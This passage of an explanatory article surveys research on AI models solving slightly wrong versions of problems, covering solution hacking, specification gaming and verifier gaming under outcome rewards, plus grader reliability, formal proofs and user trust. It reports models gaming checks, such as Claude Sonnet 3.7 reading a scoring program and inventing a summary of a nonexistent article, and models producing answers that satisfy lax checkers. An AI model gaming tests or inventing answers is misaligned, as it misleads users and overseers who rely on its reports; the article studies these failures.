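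To measure this, Ren and colleagues had 21 specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, one specialist per solution. They used these labels to build a panel of three AI judges, which decided by majority vote. No model judged its own work, and the judges did not see the stored answers. The panel then examined 3,528 solutions by 11 models to competition and research-level problems.

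Among answers that would have earned full credit, the panel flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of those by GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. Across all solutions, including incorrect ones, the rate was 2.2% on a separate set of easy problems and 37.4% on the hardest set.

The panel agreed with the specialists on 75.4% of the labelled solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the specialists found, while wrongly flagging 17% of the sound solutions. But if only 10 of 100 solutions used shortcuts, a panel with those error rates would miss about four and wrongly flag about 15, so the figures for models that seldom take shortcuts could be too high.

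The definition also depends on what the problem's writer wanted to test. In one flagged solution, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product and tried nearby primes until it found six that multiplied to the given number. An examiner might object to this method, but a user who only wanted the primes would have a correct answer that is easy to check.

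Solution hacking produces the right answer to the intended problem without a valid derivation, whereas a near-miss error has a valid derivation for a different problem. An outcome reward permits both because it depends only on the answer.

Near-miss errors and solution hacking overlap when a model drops a condition and still reaches the stored answer. Ren and colleagues call this "problem substitution" and include it in a miscellaneous category, which made up 18.7% of the flagged solutions in physics, 14.5% in chemistry and 6.7% in mathematics. The category also contains other shortcuts, so these shares don't show how common substitution is. Ren and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards cause solution hacking, but they did not train any models to test this conjecture.

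### Specification gaming

The DeepMind researchers likened Aletheia's easy readings to specification gaming, which covers any unintended behaviour that scores well. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured such behaviour in eight settings, including coding, sales and data entry. In the data-entry setting, the model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The scoring program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program, then made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

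One study compared four pairs of open-weight models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model gamed its instructions more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was larger in the coding settings (301%) than in the others (43%), perhaps because the models' training included many coding tasks.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Reinforcement learning also made the models more capable, and some of the earlier models made too little progress in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat. In one pair, the later model had also received another kind of training.

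Longer reasoning had a smaller effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed their instructions more often at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the behaviour. The two Claude models gamed their instructions at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort.

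Few of these behaviours are near-miss errors. A model that makes up a summary, for instance, is inventing an answer rather than solving a slightly different problem. The study is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more inclined to satisfy a check than that it makes them commit near-miss errors.

### The pull towards a complete answer

Under a plain outcome reward, "I could not solve this" and a wrong answer both score zero, so an attempt with even a 5% chance of success has a higher expected score than admitting failure. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same point about four benchmarks that give no credit for declining to answer. One solution that Ren and colleagues examined contains the line "I will bet on a small solution I missed."

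The reward also doesn't encourage a model to disclose a change to the problem. The model receives the same reward whether or not it writes "assuming the first payment comes in a year" above its final figure.

Training on successful answers can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) cites research by Song and colleagues in which refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems fell by roughly 80% after such training.

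One remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common scheme in which a correct answer earns a positive reward, declining earns zero and a wrong answer receives a fixed penalty. If a correct answer earns 1, the penalty is λ and the model has a probability c of being right, the expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c). This is positive when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1, or more than 75% sure if the penalty is 3.

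Rewarding a model for declining to answer can also go wrong. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that training can collapse when a model can choose to decline. In Bottman and Oblomkov's school-mathematics task, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. By their rule, the model should learn to stop answering if "I don't know" earns more than about 70% of the reward for a correct answer.

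Penalizing wrong answers is also a poor remedy for near-miss errors. The penalty discourages low-confidence answers, but a model that misses a change to the problem may still have high confidence in its answer. If the problem it solved instead has the same final answer, the penalty doesn't apply.

Allowing models to decline has had mixed results. In three settings with impossible tasks, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models they could stop or skip a task. This greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI and xAI models, but gaming by the other models stayed the same or rose slightly. Ren and colleagues tried four prompts that discouraged shortcuts and let models say they could not solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest prompt, the share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and models declined 22.5% of the problems.

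### Incentives or gaps in ability

The rival explanation is that models make near-miss errors because they don't understand the problem they were given. On this view, the errors will become rarer as models improve.

Shortcuts have declined in some model families. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions on the same problems and found that the share of hacked solutions fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, the share fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

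The incentive explanation also predicts a decline. As a model gets better at careful solving, s rises above q on more kinds of problem, and the shortcut no longer earns more reward there. A decline therefore can't settle the dispute. Changing the reward while keeping the starting model the same gives more useful evidence.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied how training can reward the wrong problem, using logic puzzles about trains. The model is told which trains go east and must find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple checker tests only whether the proposed rule gives each train the right label, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains. A stricter checker renames the trains, which leaves a real rule correct but makes a list useless. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with each checker.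 The copy trained with the simple checker increasingly produced answers that failed the stricter test, while the other almost never did.

Listing the trains solves a slightly different problem, recording which trains go east, so this is close to a near-miss error. The experiment shows that a reward can cause this kind of substitution, at least in one type of puzzle. Among existing models, Helff and colleagues found shortcuts in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained with this type of reinforcement learning, but none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 occurred in the harder half of the puzzle levels.

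Bottman and Oblomkov provide another reason to doubt that lack of knowledge explains all of these errors. In one of their logic tasks, after training had led a model to give the safe answer almost every time, a simple classifier could still read the correct answer from the model's internal activity.

Other experiments support the competence explanation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models with either a weak set of about three tests per task or a stronger set of about 105. The weak tests accepted some wrong programs, but these did not become more common over 400 training steps, and the untrained models had already produced the same wrong outputs. On new tasks, the main model's scores after training with each set differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Zhang registered the study's plan in advance, which makes this result more convincing, but the study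 covers only small models and short training.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that small models failed to improve on many hard mathematics problems even though some of their attempts earned a reward. The correct answers often came from incoherent or mistaken reasoning. Giving the models more rewarded examples did not help, but extensive further training before the reinforcement learning stage led them to represent the hard problems more like the others. This suggests a gap in ability that rewards alone could not fix.

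Helff and colleagues' results and Zhang's seem to conflict, possibly because the shortcuts differed. A list of trains passes the simple checker on every puzzle, whereas a wrong program usually passes the tests for only one task. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that this difference explains why studies disagree. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, but the share averaged 16% when the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64.

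This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give that answer on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to do so. The ten runs averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56%. Even so, widely accepted wrong answers did better than rarely accepted ones at every training speed that worked. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also found that the pattern of a checker's mistakes can matter more than their overall number.

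If this applies to larger models, the most persistent substitutions should be those that match the stored answer on many training questions. One example would be treating every annuity as if its first payment came in a year, because many textbook questions use that convention. A substitution that matches the stored answer on only one question, by coincidence, should tend to disappear.

Ren and colleagues' results with their strictest prompt suggest that incentives and ability both matter. When the prompt discouraged shortcuts on hard problems, the share of answers that were both correct and sound fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. That share should have risen if the models had been taking shortcuts on problems they could solve properly. They mostly lacked the ability, and the reward may explain why they answered anyway. On competition mathematics, a different prompt raised the share from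 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had sometimes failed to do the intended work even though they could.

There is good evidence that rewards can produce shortcuts, and fairly good evidence that models use them most when a problem is hard. The evidence that rewards cause near-miss errors in economics is weaker, but a controlled test would be straightforward. Researchers could train two copies of a model on present-bias problems, rewarding one whenever the first-period amount is correct and the other only when all three amounts are correct. If the first copy then confused the two plans more often on new problems, the difference in rewards would be the cause.

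### Grading more than the answer

Final-answer checking accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), published before reasoning models became common, identified this as the method's main weakness. In that study, a model trained on judgements of each step was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

Mang and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning by scoring each solution against a list of requirements written for that problem. This reduced Miracle Steps by 71% compared with rewarding only the final answer. On a 2024 competition, the share of problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

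Work from late 2026 relies more on programs that check parts of a solution. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards a correct answer, a proof that passes a checker, and agreement between the reasoning, the proof and the final decision, but it doesn't check every sentence of the reasoning. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tests separate parts of a program. In its example, two programs run without errors and produce the answers they report, but only one treats even and odd numbers differently, as the problem requires. A test of the even case exposes the condition missing from the other. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead proposes checking whether a sample of responses are actually correct during training and using the results to correct the reward.

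Grading each step won't necessarily prevent near-miss errors, because every step may be valid for the neighbouring problem. Graders have to check requirements taken from the original question, as in Mang and colleagues' lists or the test of the even case. Rewarding models for stating their assumptions would be a more direct remedy, because it would encourage them to disclose changes to the problem even when the final answer happens to be correct.

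## What automatic checks catch and what they miss

Checks on finished answers face the same difficulty as step-by-step grading. A check compares an answer with some statement of the problem, so if that statement is the model's own, slightly different version, a near-miss error passes. For example, if a model puts an annuity's first payment on the wrong date, redoing the sum, running it as a program or even proving the formula in Lean will only confirm the wrong value.

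Such checks catch slips much more often than near-miss errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, 10 contain slips and 10 are near-miss errors. A check catches 9 of the slips but only 2 of the near-miss errors. Of the 89 answers left, 9 are wrong. The check is worth running because it cuts the share of wrong answers from 20% to about 10%, but near-miss errors now make up 8 of the 9 remaining errors instead of half.

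Running the same check again would probably do little, since an error that passed once will usually pass again for the same reason. False alarms also reduce the benefit. If the check wrongly rejects 14 of the 80 right answers, 12% of the 75 remaining answers are wrong.

### Rereading by the same model

The easiest check is to ask the model to review its own answer, but a model that misread the question once may misread it again. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for differences between judges and between the models that wrote the answers.

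*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the same bias in models that checked their own solutions or those of a model from the same family. Across families too, a model accepted another model's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more alike.

Neither result separates misreadings from other errors, because two readings by the same model could share a gap in knowledge as easily as a misunderstanding of the question.

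### Models as graders

A second model may notice a changed condition that the first missed. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models grade university-level proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts and seven models graded them. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Out of 100 proofs, the experts would fail about 32, and GPT-5.2 Pro would pass 12 of those. It passed 74 out of 100 overall, so about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed.

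A judge's overall pass rate can be close to the experts' even when many of its verdicts are wrong. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2% of the proofs, but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the valid ones.

At least one of the flaws resembles a near-miss error. On a problem about arbitrary graphs, models assumed the graph was finite, which makes the theorem narrower than the one requested. Gonzalez and colleagues use "near-miss" more loosely, for any proof that is almost right, and they don't report how often the judges overlooked a changed problem. The judges are also older models, all released by the end of 2025.

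Stricter instructions made little difference to how well GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched the experts'. When the grading guide penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation, the correlation went from 0.69 to 0.67. This is weak evidence that instructions don't matter, because the experts had not graded by that guide, and a judge that followed it faithfully might have agreed with them less.

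Gonzalez and colleagues also found almost no tendency for judges to favour proofs from their own model family, unlike the studies of self-checking. The tasks differ, so it is unclear how much a judge from another company helps with proofs.

Programs that look for one type of fault catch a narrower range of errors. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built one tool that looks up a proof's citations and another that flags unsupported claims introduced by phrases such as "well-known". A proof of the wrong theorem may cite real papers and justify every step. They say neither tool can detect an unstated change to the problem.

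### When the final answer is right

Judges find flawed reasoning harder to detect when it leads to a correct answer. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied this in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, using students' answers on Eedi, a mathematics teaching platform. A student asked for (−8) − (−5) might take 5 from 8 and make the result negative because the question contains negative numbers. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

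Only 343 of 20,964 responses combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of them. In the test set, a small model trained on labelled responses detected 57% of these cases, and Gemini 3 Flash detected 84%. Imran and Bulathwela also gave Gemini 400 model-written mathematics solutions, each with a reasoning error. It found the error in 93.5% of the solutions with a wrong final answer, but in only 83% of those with a right one.

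A model that detects more flawed reasoning can also raise many false alarms. In *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested the open-weight model Gemma 4. Given a description of the expected reasoning, it detected 84% of the correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the responses whose answer and reasoning were both sound. Because flawed cases were so rare, it raised about eight false alarms for every flawed case it detected. Without the description, it detected just as many flawed cases but flagged 25.4% of the sound responses.

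These students had misconceptions and were not solving a neighbouring problem. But a judge faces the same difficulty when a near-miss error happens to give the right number, as the locked-in plan does for the first period of the food example.

### Running code and taking a vote

Running a program can expose many slips, but tests find a substitution only if they include a case where it changes the result. The clearest example comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeats a 1986 experiment. The original experiment had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, to test whether separately written programs fail on different inputs. If they do, a majority vote would hide most failures.

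Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, 21 of those 48 programs failed at least once.

Part of the specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. The most common fault, which occurred in many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points instead. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an obtuse angle. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. A program that uses the larger circle will wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.2.

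The mistake rarely affected the output. Within each programming language, two or more programs failed together on 419 of the million inputs, apparently because of this substitution. At that rate, 200 random tests have an 8% chance of including at least one of these inputs. A single test with an obtuse triangle and a suitable radius would have exposed the error.

Programs from several companies' tools made the same mistake, although none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. On 429 inputs, at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with 115 inputs expected if the failures had been independent.

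A majority vote still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. Eighteen programs had between 100 and 1,000 failures each, and 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups contain at least two of them. If all 18 shared the same mistake, all 5,406 groups would fail. The number of groups that actually failed at least once was close to that, at 5,452.

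If a share p of models makes the same substitution, a vote among three randomly chosen models gets the problem wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is 22% when p is 30%, and 65% when p is 60%. Voting therefore reduces the error rate when a minority of models make the substitution, but increases it when most of them do.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found similar overlap in a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, a gain 44% as large as independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference.

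Programs that failed different tests often had the same fault. One problem depended on how values were arranged on a grid. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used only overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the arrangement. A reviewer who compared only the test results could have mistaken this shared fault for independent errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models share fewer mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions, found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they were generally accurate or came from the same developer.

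None of this measures shared misreadings in economics. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both judged the refrigerator loan by its total payments, but that is only one question. A measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) could be adapted to do this. It compares five answers from one model with five from another, in all 25 pairings, and leaves out the pairs where both are right. Suppose one model gives a particular wrong answer three times, the other gives it twice, and their other answers are right. The two models then share that wrong answer in 6 of the 19 remaining pairs, or 32%. Comparing how the models formulate the problem, instead of their final answers, would show how often they make the same substitution.

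### Residuals of the Euler equation

Economists often test a numerical solution by putting it back into the Euler equation. The residual, the difference between the two sides, should be close to zero. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used neural networks to solve saving problems and reported residuals mostly between 0.0001 and 0.001. Small residuals are good evidence that a plan solves the equations, but they can't show that the equations describe the intended problem.

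In the food example, the intended problem concerns a present-biased person who can't commit to a plan. A model that treats the weight of 0.5 on later periods as an ordinary discount factor uses the conditions 1/c₁ = 0.5/c₂ and 1/c₂ = 0.5/c₃. Its plan of 57.1, 28.6 and 14.3 satisfies both, because each amount is half the previous one.

A model that assumes the person can lock in a plan uses 1/c₁ = 0.5/c₂ and 0.5/c₂ = 0.5/c₃. Its plan of 50, 25 and 25 satisfies both exactly, so neither wrong answer leaves a residual in its own equations.

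In the intended problem, the person in the second period compares eating now with eating in the third, so 1/c₂ = 0.5/c₃. In the first period, the person allows for the fact that any saved food will later be split two to one between the second and third periods, so 1/c₁ = 0.5 × (2/3)/c₂ + 0.5 × (1/3)/c₃.

The last two columns of the table use these conditions. They give the value of saving one more unit compared with eating it immediately, so zero means the plan passes.

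| Plan | Residuals in its own equations | Intended problem, period 1 | Intended problem, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to commit: 50, 33.3, 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked in: 50, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 | −50% |
| Ordinary discount factor: 57.1, 28.6, 14.3 | 0 | +33% | 0 |

Each wrong plan fails only one of the intended problem's two conditions, so even a check with the right equations would miss one of the errors if it covered only one period.

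Euler residuals can also miss an error when the equations are right. For the household that can't borrow, the plan to spend 40, 60 and 60 passes, because the equal-spending rule applies only between the second and third years. Only a budget check reveals the 20 left unspent.

### Formal proof

A formal proof removes nearly all doubt about the steps, but it proves only the encoded statement, as with Erdős Problem 728, and that statement is hard to write correctly.

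*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection that Google DeepMind runs with outside contributors. It contains 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. By November 2026, contributors had corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended problem. In 252 cases (87%), the original text was clear and the error came from translating it into Lean. Another 23 cases involved unstated conventions, and in 16 the source was wrong.

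One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + 5x + 1. In Lean, a polynomial also has a coefficient of zero for every higher power of x. Zero is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true. Subtraction can cause similar problems because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

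An audit of 100 statements in one of the project's test sets found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these differed slightly but were at least as hard as intended, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so a solver could get credit for an easier problem.

The project also looks for such faults by regularly running theorem-proving programs that try to prove or disprove the statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find that the statement was faulty. Faulty statements are often easier to settle than the intended ones, as in the Erdős study, where Aletheia's AI checker approved many answers to unintended questions.

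A mismatch doesn't always invalidate a proof. The encoded version of Erdős Problem 124 contained an extra assumption, but the AI system Aristotle proved the result without using it, so the proof also covered the intended statement.

Formal proofs are safer when other people write the statement before anyone solves the problem, because the solver can't choose an easier version. OpenAI's formal proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under an outside force used the project's existing statement, with only technical changes. Formal proofs have similarly confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when polynomial maps can be reversed.

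### Four economics papers with known errors

Most published economic theory has no formal version, so a user who wants to check a paper will probably upload it and ask a model whether the proof is right. In May 2026, Toda, an economist at Emory University, tried this with four published papers, each containing an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct (*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, 2026).

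The main case was a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole on asset bubbles, which occur when an asset costs more than the present value of its payouts. According to part of the paper's first proposition, an economy can't be in equilibrium without a bubble under certain conditions. The proof relies on the claim that as the payouts become negligible, the interest rate approaches the rate in an economy without payouts. Pham and Toda had shown with a counterexample that the proposition is false as stated.

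Every model began by endorsing the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash called the proof logically sound, but its defence confused local stability, which Tirole had assumed, with global stability, which its argument needed. A steady state is locally stable if the economy returns to it from nearby, and globally stable if the economy reaches it from any starting point. When a number is squared repeatedly, for example, zero is locally but not globally stable, because starting from 0.5 gives 0.25, 0.0625 and so on towards zero, while starting from 2 gives 4, 16 and ever larger numbers.

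When Toda pointed this out, Gemini conceded the point but claimed that the economy would converge anyway because it moves steadily in one direction. That argument works for a neighbouring problem, an economy without payouts, which has only one changing variable, but Tirole's economy has two. Gemini also did not rule out the troublesome case, in which the interest rate rises without limit while capital shrinks to nothing. It admitted the mistake only after Toda uploaded the published correction.

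Claude Opus 4.8 also called the proposition correct at first and acknowledged the gap after a few challenges. It then tried to construct a counterexample and failed. Toda gave it the production function (the relation between the economy's capital and its output) from the published correction. Claude solved the model numerically and presented the result as a counterexample, but the example violated one of the proposition's assumptions. It could therefore refute only a broader claim without that assumption, which Tirole had not made.

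Refine, a paid service that reviews research papers, initially raised only minor issues. After several exchanges, it accepted that the proof was incomplete, and it produced a counterexample with some details missing.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did best. It first answered that the result and core logic were correct, but that the printed proof was not fully rigorous. When Toda asked about the faulty step, it correctly answered that the conclusion did not follow. After several more prompts, it gave a valid counterexample with a complete proof. The model probably didn't copy the published counterexample, because its own was different and Toda had turned off its memory and web search. However, a draft of the correction had been online since July 2025.

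The other three papers had different faults. A proof in a 1992 paper by Kocherlakota wrongly assumed that a sequence that never settles must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. A counterexample is sin(√t), which swings between −1 and 1 forever while its steps shrink towards zero. A 2018 paper by Miao and Wang used "bubble" in a non-standard sense, and a 2019 paper by Stachurski and Toda had a gap in a proof. The table gives each model's first verdict.

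| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Proof sound | Proposition correct | Result correct, proof not fully rigorous |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Proof sound | Proof essentially correct | Found the error |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | Model has standard bubbles | No standard bubbles | No standard bubbles |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Proof sound | Proof correct | Found gaps |

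Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. This holds for Tirole's paper but is too strong for the other three, where ChatGPT Pro identified the problem from the first prompt. Those prompts helped by naming the result to check, and the one about Miao and Wang also explained the standard definition of a bubble. Corrections or critiques of all three papers were public before the test, so the model may have seen them in training.

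All four papers contained errors, so the test can't show how often a model would find fault with a correct proof. This matters because the models often conceded when Toda challenged them, and they might have conceded to a mistaken objection too. A valid counterexample is much better evidence of an error than a concession, because a reader can check it against the proposition's assumptions.

### A new proof in econometrics

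In *AI in Econometric Theory*, Andrews and Mikusheva (October 2026) reported a success with a newer model in work on two-stage least squares, a common method for estimating cause and effect. The method uses "instruments", variables that influence the cause and affect the outcome only through it. If the instruments have little influence on the cause, the method in effect divides by a number close to zero, and its estimates become erratic.

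Andrews and Mikusheva had been trying on and off since 2019 to prove that another estimator is always at least as good and sometimes better. They had proved this only under restrictive conditions and couldn't write down the better estimator. GPT-6 Astra proved the result without those conditions and gave formulas for better estimators. When there are at least three instruments and the data show that they have almost no influence, these formulas pull the estimate towards a quantity that can't become extreme. This lowers the average squared error whatever the true values are.

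The two economists reviewed the proofs carefully, had AI models check them, and provided a formal version in Lean. They had worked on the question for years, so they were well placed to notice if the model had proved something easier. In Toda's test, by contrast, older models had to find faults in other people's proofs, so the two results don't measure progress on the same task. The newer models still could not find a formula for a better estimator that no other estimator improves on.

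The theorem assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution exactly and that their covariance (how they vary together) is known. The note states that it does not prove the same result for estimators that researchers could use on real data, where they have to estimate the covariance. In simulations based on 70 published specifications, the new estimators reduced mean squared error by less than 0.1% on average at the estimated coefficients. The formal proof can't show whether applied researchers should change their method, because the encoded statement did not address that question.

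## Why people accept these answers

Most people who ask a chatbot about a loan read the answer and decide whether it looks right, rather than building a formal proof or asking several models. This catches many errors because they leave visible faults, but near-miss errors usually don't.

### What a reader can see

Suppose the first of the twenty yearly payments of 1,000 is due now, and a model values the payments at 12,462 instead of the correct 13,085. The explanation reads well and uses the usual symbols, and the answer is a plausible size. At 5% interest, the payments must be worth less than their total of 20,000 and more than 7,538, the present value of 20,000 received in twenty years. Anyone who repeats the arithmetic will also get 12,462, and the formula is standard in finance textbooks.

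These checks do catch other errors. A misplaced decimal point would give 124,620, which is far more than the payments add up to. But a reader can tell that 12,462 is wrong only by checking it against the date in the question.

Smith's article implied that GPT-5's car-loan advice was faulty, but Mind Matters reports that a few readers, persuaded by the model's confident tone, wrongly assumed that any error must be in the mathematics. They found the figures slightly off but close. Smith thinks these readers would have chosen the wrong loan if the decision had been theirs, but this is a guess about a handful of people.

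Several readers laughed out loud at another of GPT-5's answers, a drawing of a possum with the nose label pointing to a leg and the tail label pointing to a foot. People can see that mistake without training, but nothing in the loan answer looked out of place.

Stronger models also make fewer visible errors. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested 20 AI agents on building financial spreadsheets. Among the eight weaker agents, 47% of failed attempts came from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet, such as blank answer cells or formulas that displayed an error message. For the 12 Claude and GPT agents, the figure was 13%, while 85% of failures came from misreading the task or from poor professional judgement. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors but no fewer errors of the other two kinds.

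In similar work described in *FrontierFinance* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 sometimes linked projections to the wrong time periods or put unsupported values among valid results, where only a detailed inspection would reveal them. The models produced complete drafts about 20 times faster than human analysts. A careful inspection could therefore take much longer than drafting, which makes it tempting to skip.

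### Engineering students and GPT-5.1

*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) tested how well 38 engineering students could spot a model's errors. The students saw four multiple-choice physics questions, each with GPT-5.1's answer and a short rationale. They judged whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. Two of the solutions were wrong, both because of conceptual mistakes that the model made in most of its 100 attempts at the question.

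| Question | GPT-5.1's answer | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 36 of 38 (94.7%) |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 of 38 (68.4%) |

The students accepted 7.9% of wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of right ones, so they erred toward suspicion. Deutsch and Oca conclude that students do not reliably detect such errors, which is harsh given that these students caught 92% of them.

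Students' confidence ratings were mostly high whether or not their judgements were right, including in several of the six cases where they accepted a wrong solution. Students who used AI more often tended to judge fewer solutions correctly (a rank correlation of −0.36). So did those who felt more confident about spotting errors (−0.30), although that result could be due to chance. Both correlations are rough because there were only four questions and 38 students. They also don't show that using AI makes students worse at judging solutions, since weaker students may use it more.

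Near-miss errors are probably harder to detect than the wrong answers in the survey. The students' task was to judge correctness, so they were looking for mistakes, and all of them had taken or were taking a relevant course. They could also choose their own answer from the options and compare it with the model's. To make that comparison, a reader of a long financial calculation would have to solve the intended problem.

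### When people receive wrong advice

People do much worse when they have to answer a question and a chatbot is there to help. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave with problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people look beyond the first answer that comes to mind. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Ten cents is the answer to a slightly different problem, in which the bat costs exactly $1.

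According to PsyPost, people got about 46% of the problems right working alone, 71% with a chatbot that gave the correct answer, and about 31% with one that gave a faulty answer. Having the chatbot raised their confidence even when its advice was wrong. People who trusted technology more were more likely to follow faulty advice, while those who enjoyed thinking hard were more likely to reject it. The article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that, overall, 1,372 participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

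Relying on the chatbot can still be sensible. At these rates, people would do better with it than without it if it were right on more than 37.5% of the problems, since 0.375 × 71 + 0.625 × 31 = 46. Current models easily exceed that accuracy on short puzzles. When the model is wrong, however, people do worse with it, missing some questions they would have answered correctly by themselves.

A confident answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives the main figures. Without AI, people chose "I don't know" 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With AI, they chose it 3% of the time and were right 9% of the time. Paying people for accuracy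 raised these rates only to 8% and 16%.

The researchers deliberately chose a model that was bad at these questions, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use. The near-disappearance of "I don't know" matters more for near-miss errors. A borrower who can't tell which loan is cheaper might ask someone else, but has less reason to after getting a clear recommendation.

### Judging financial advice

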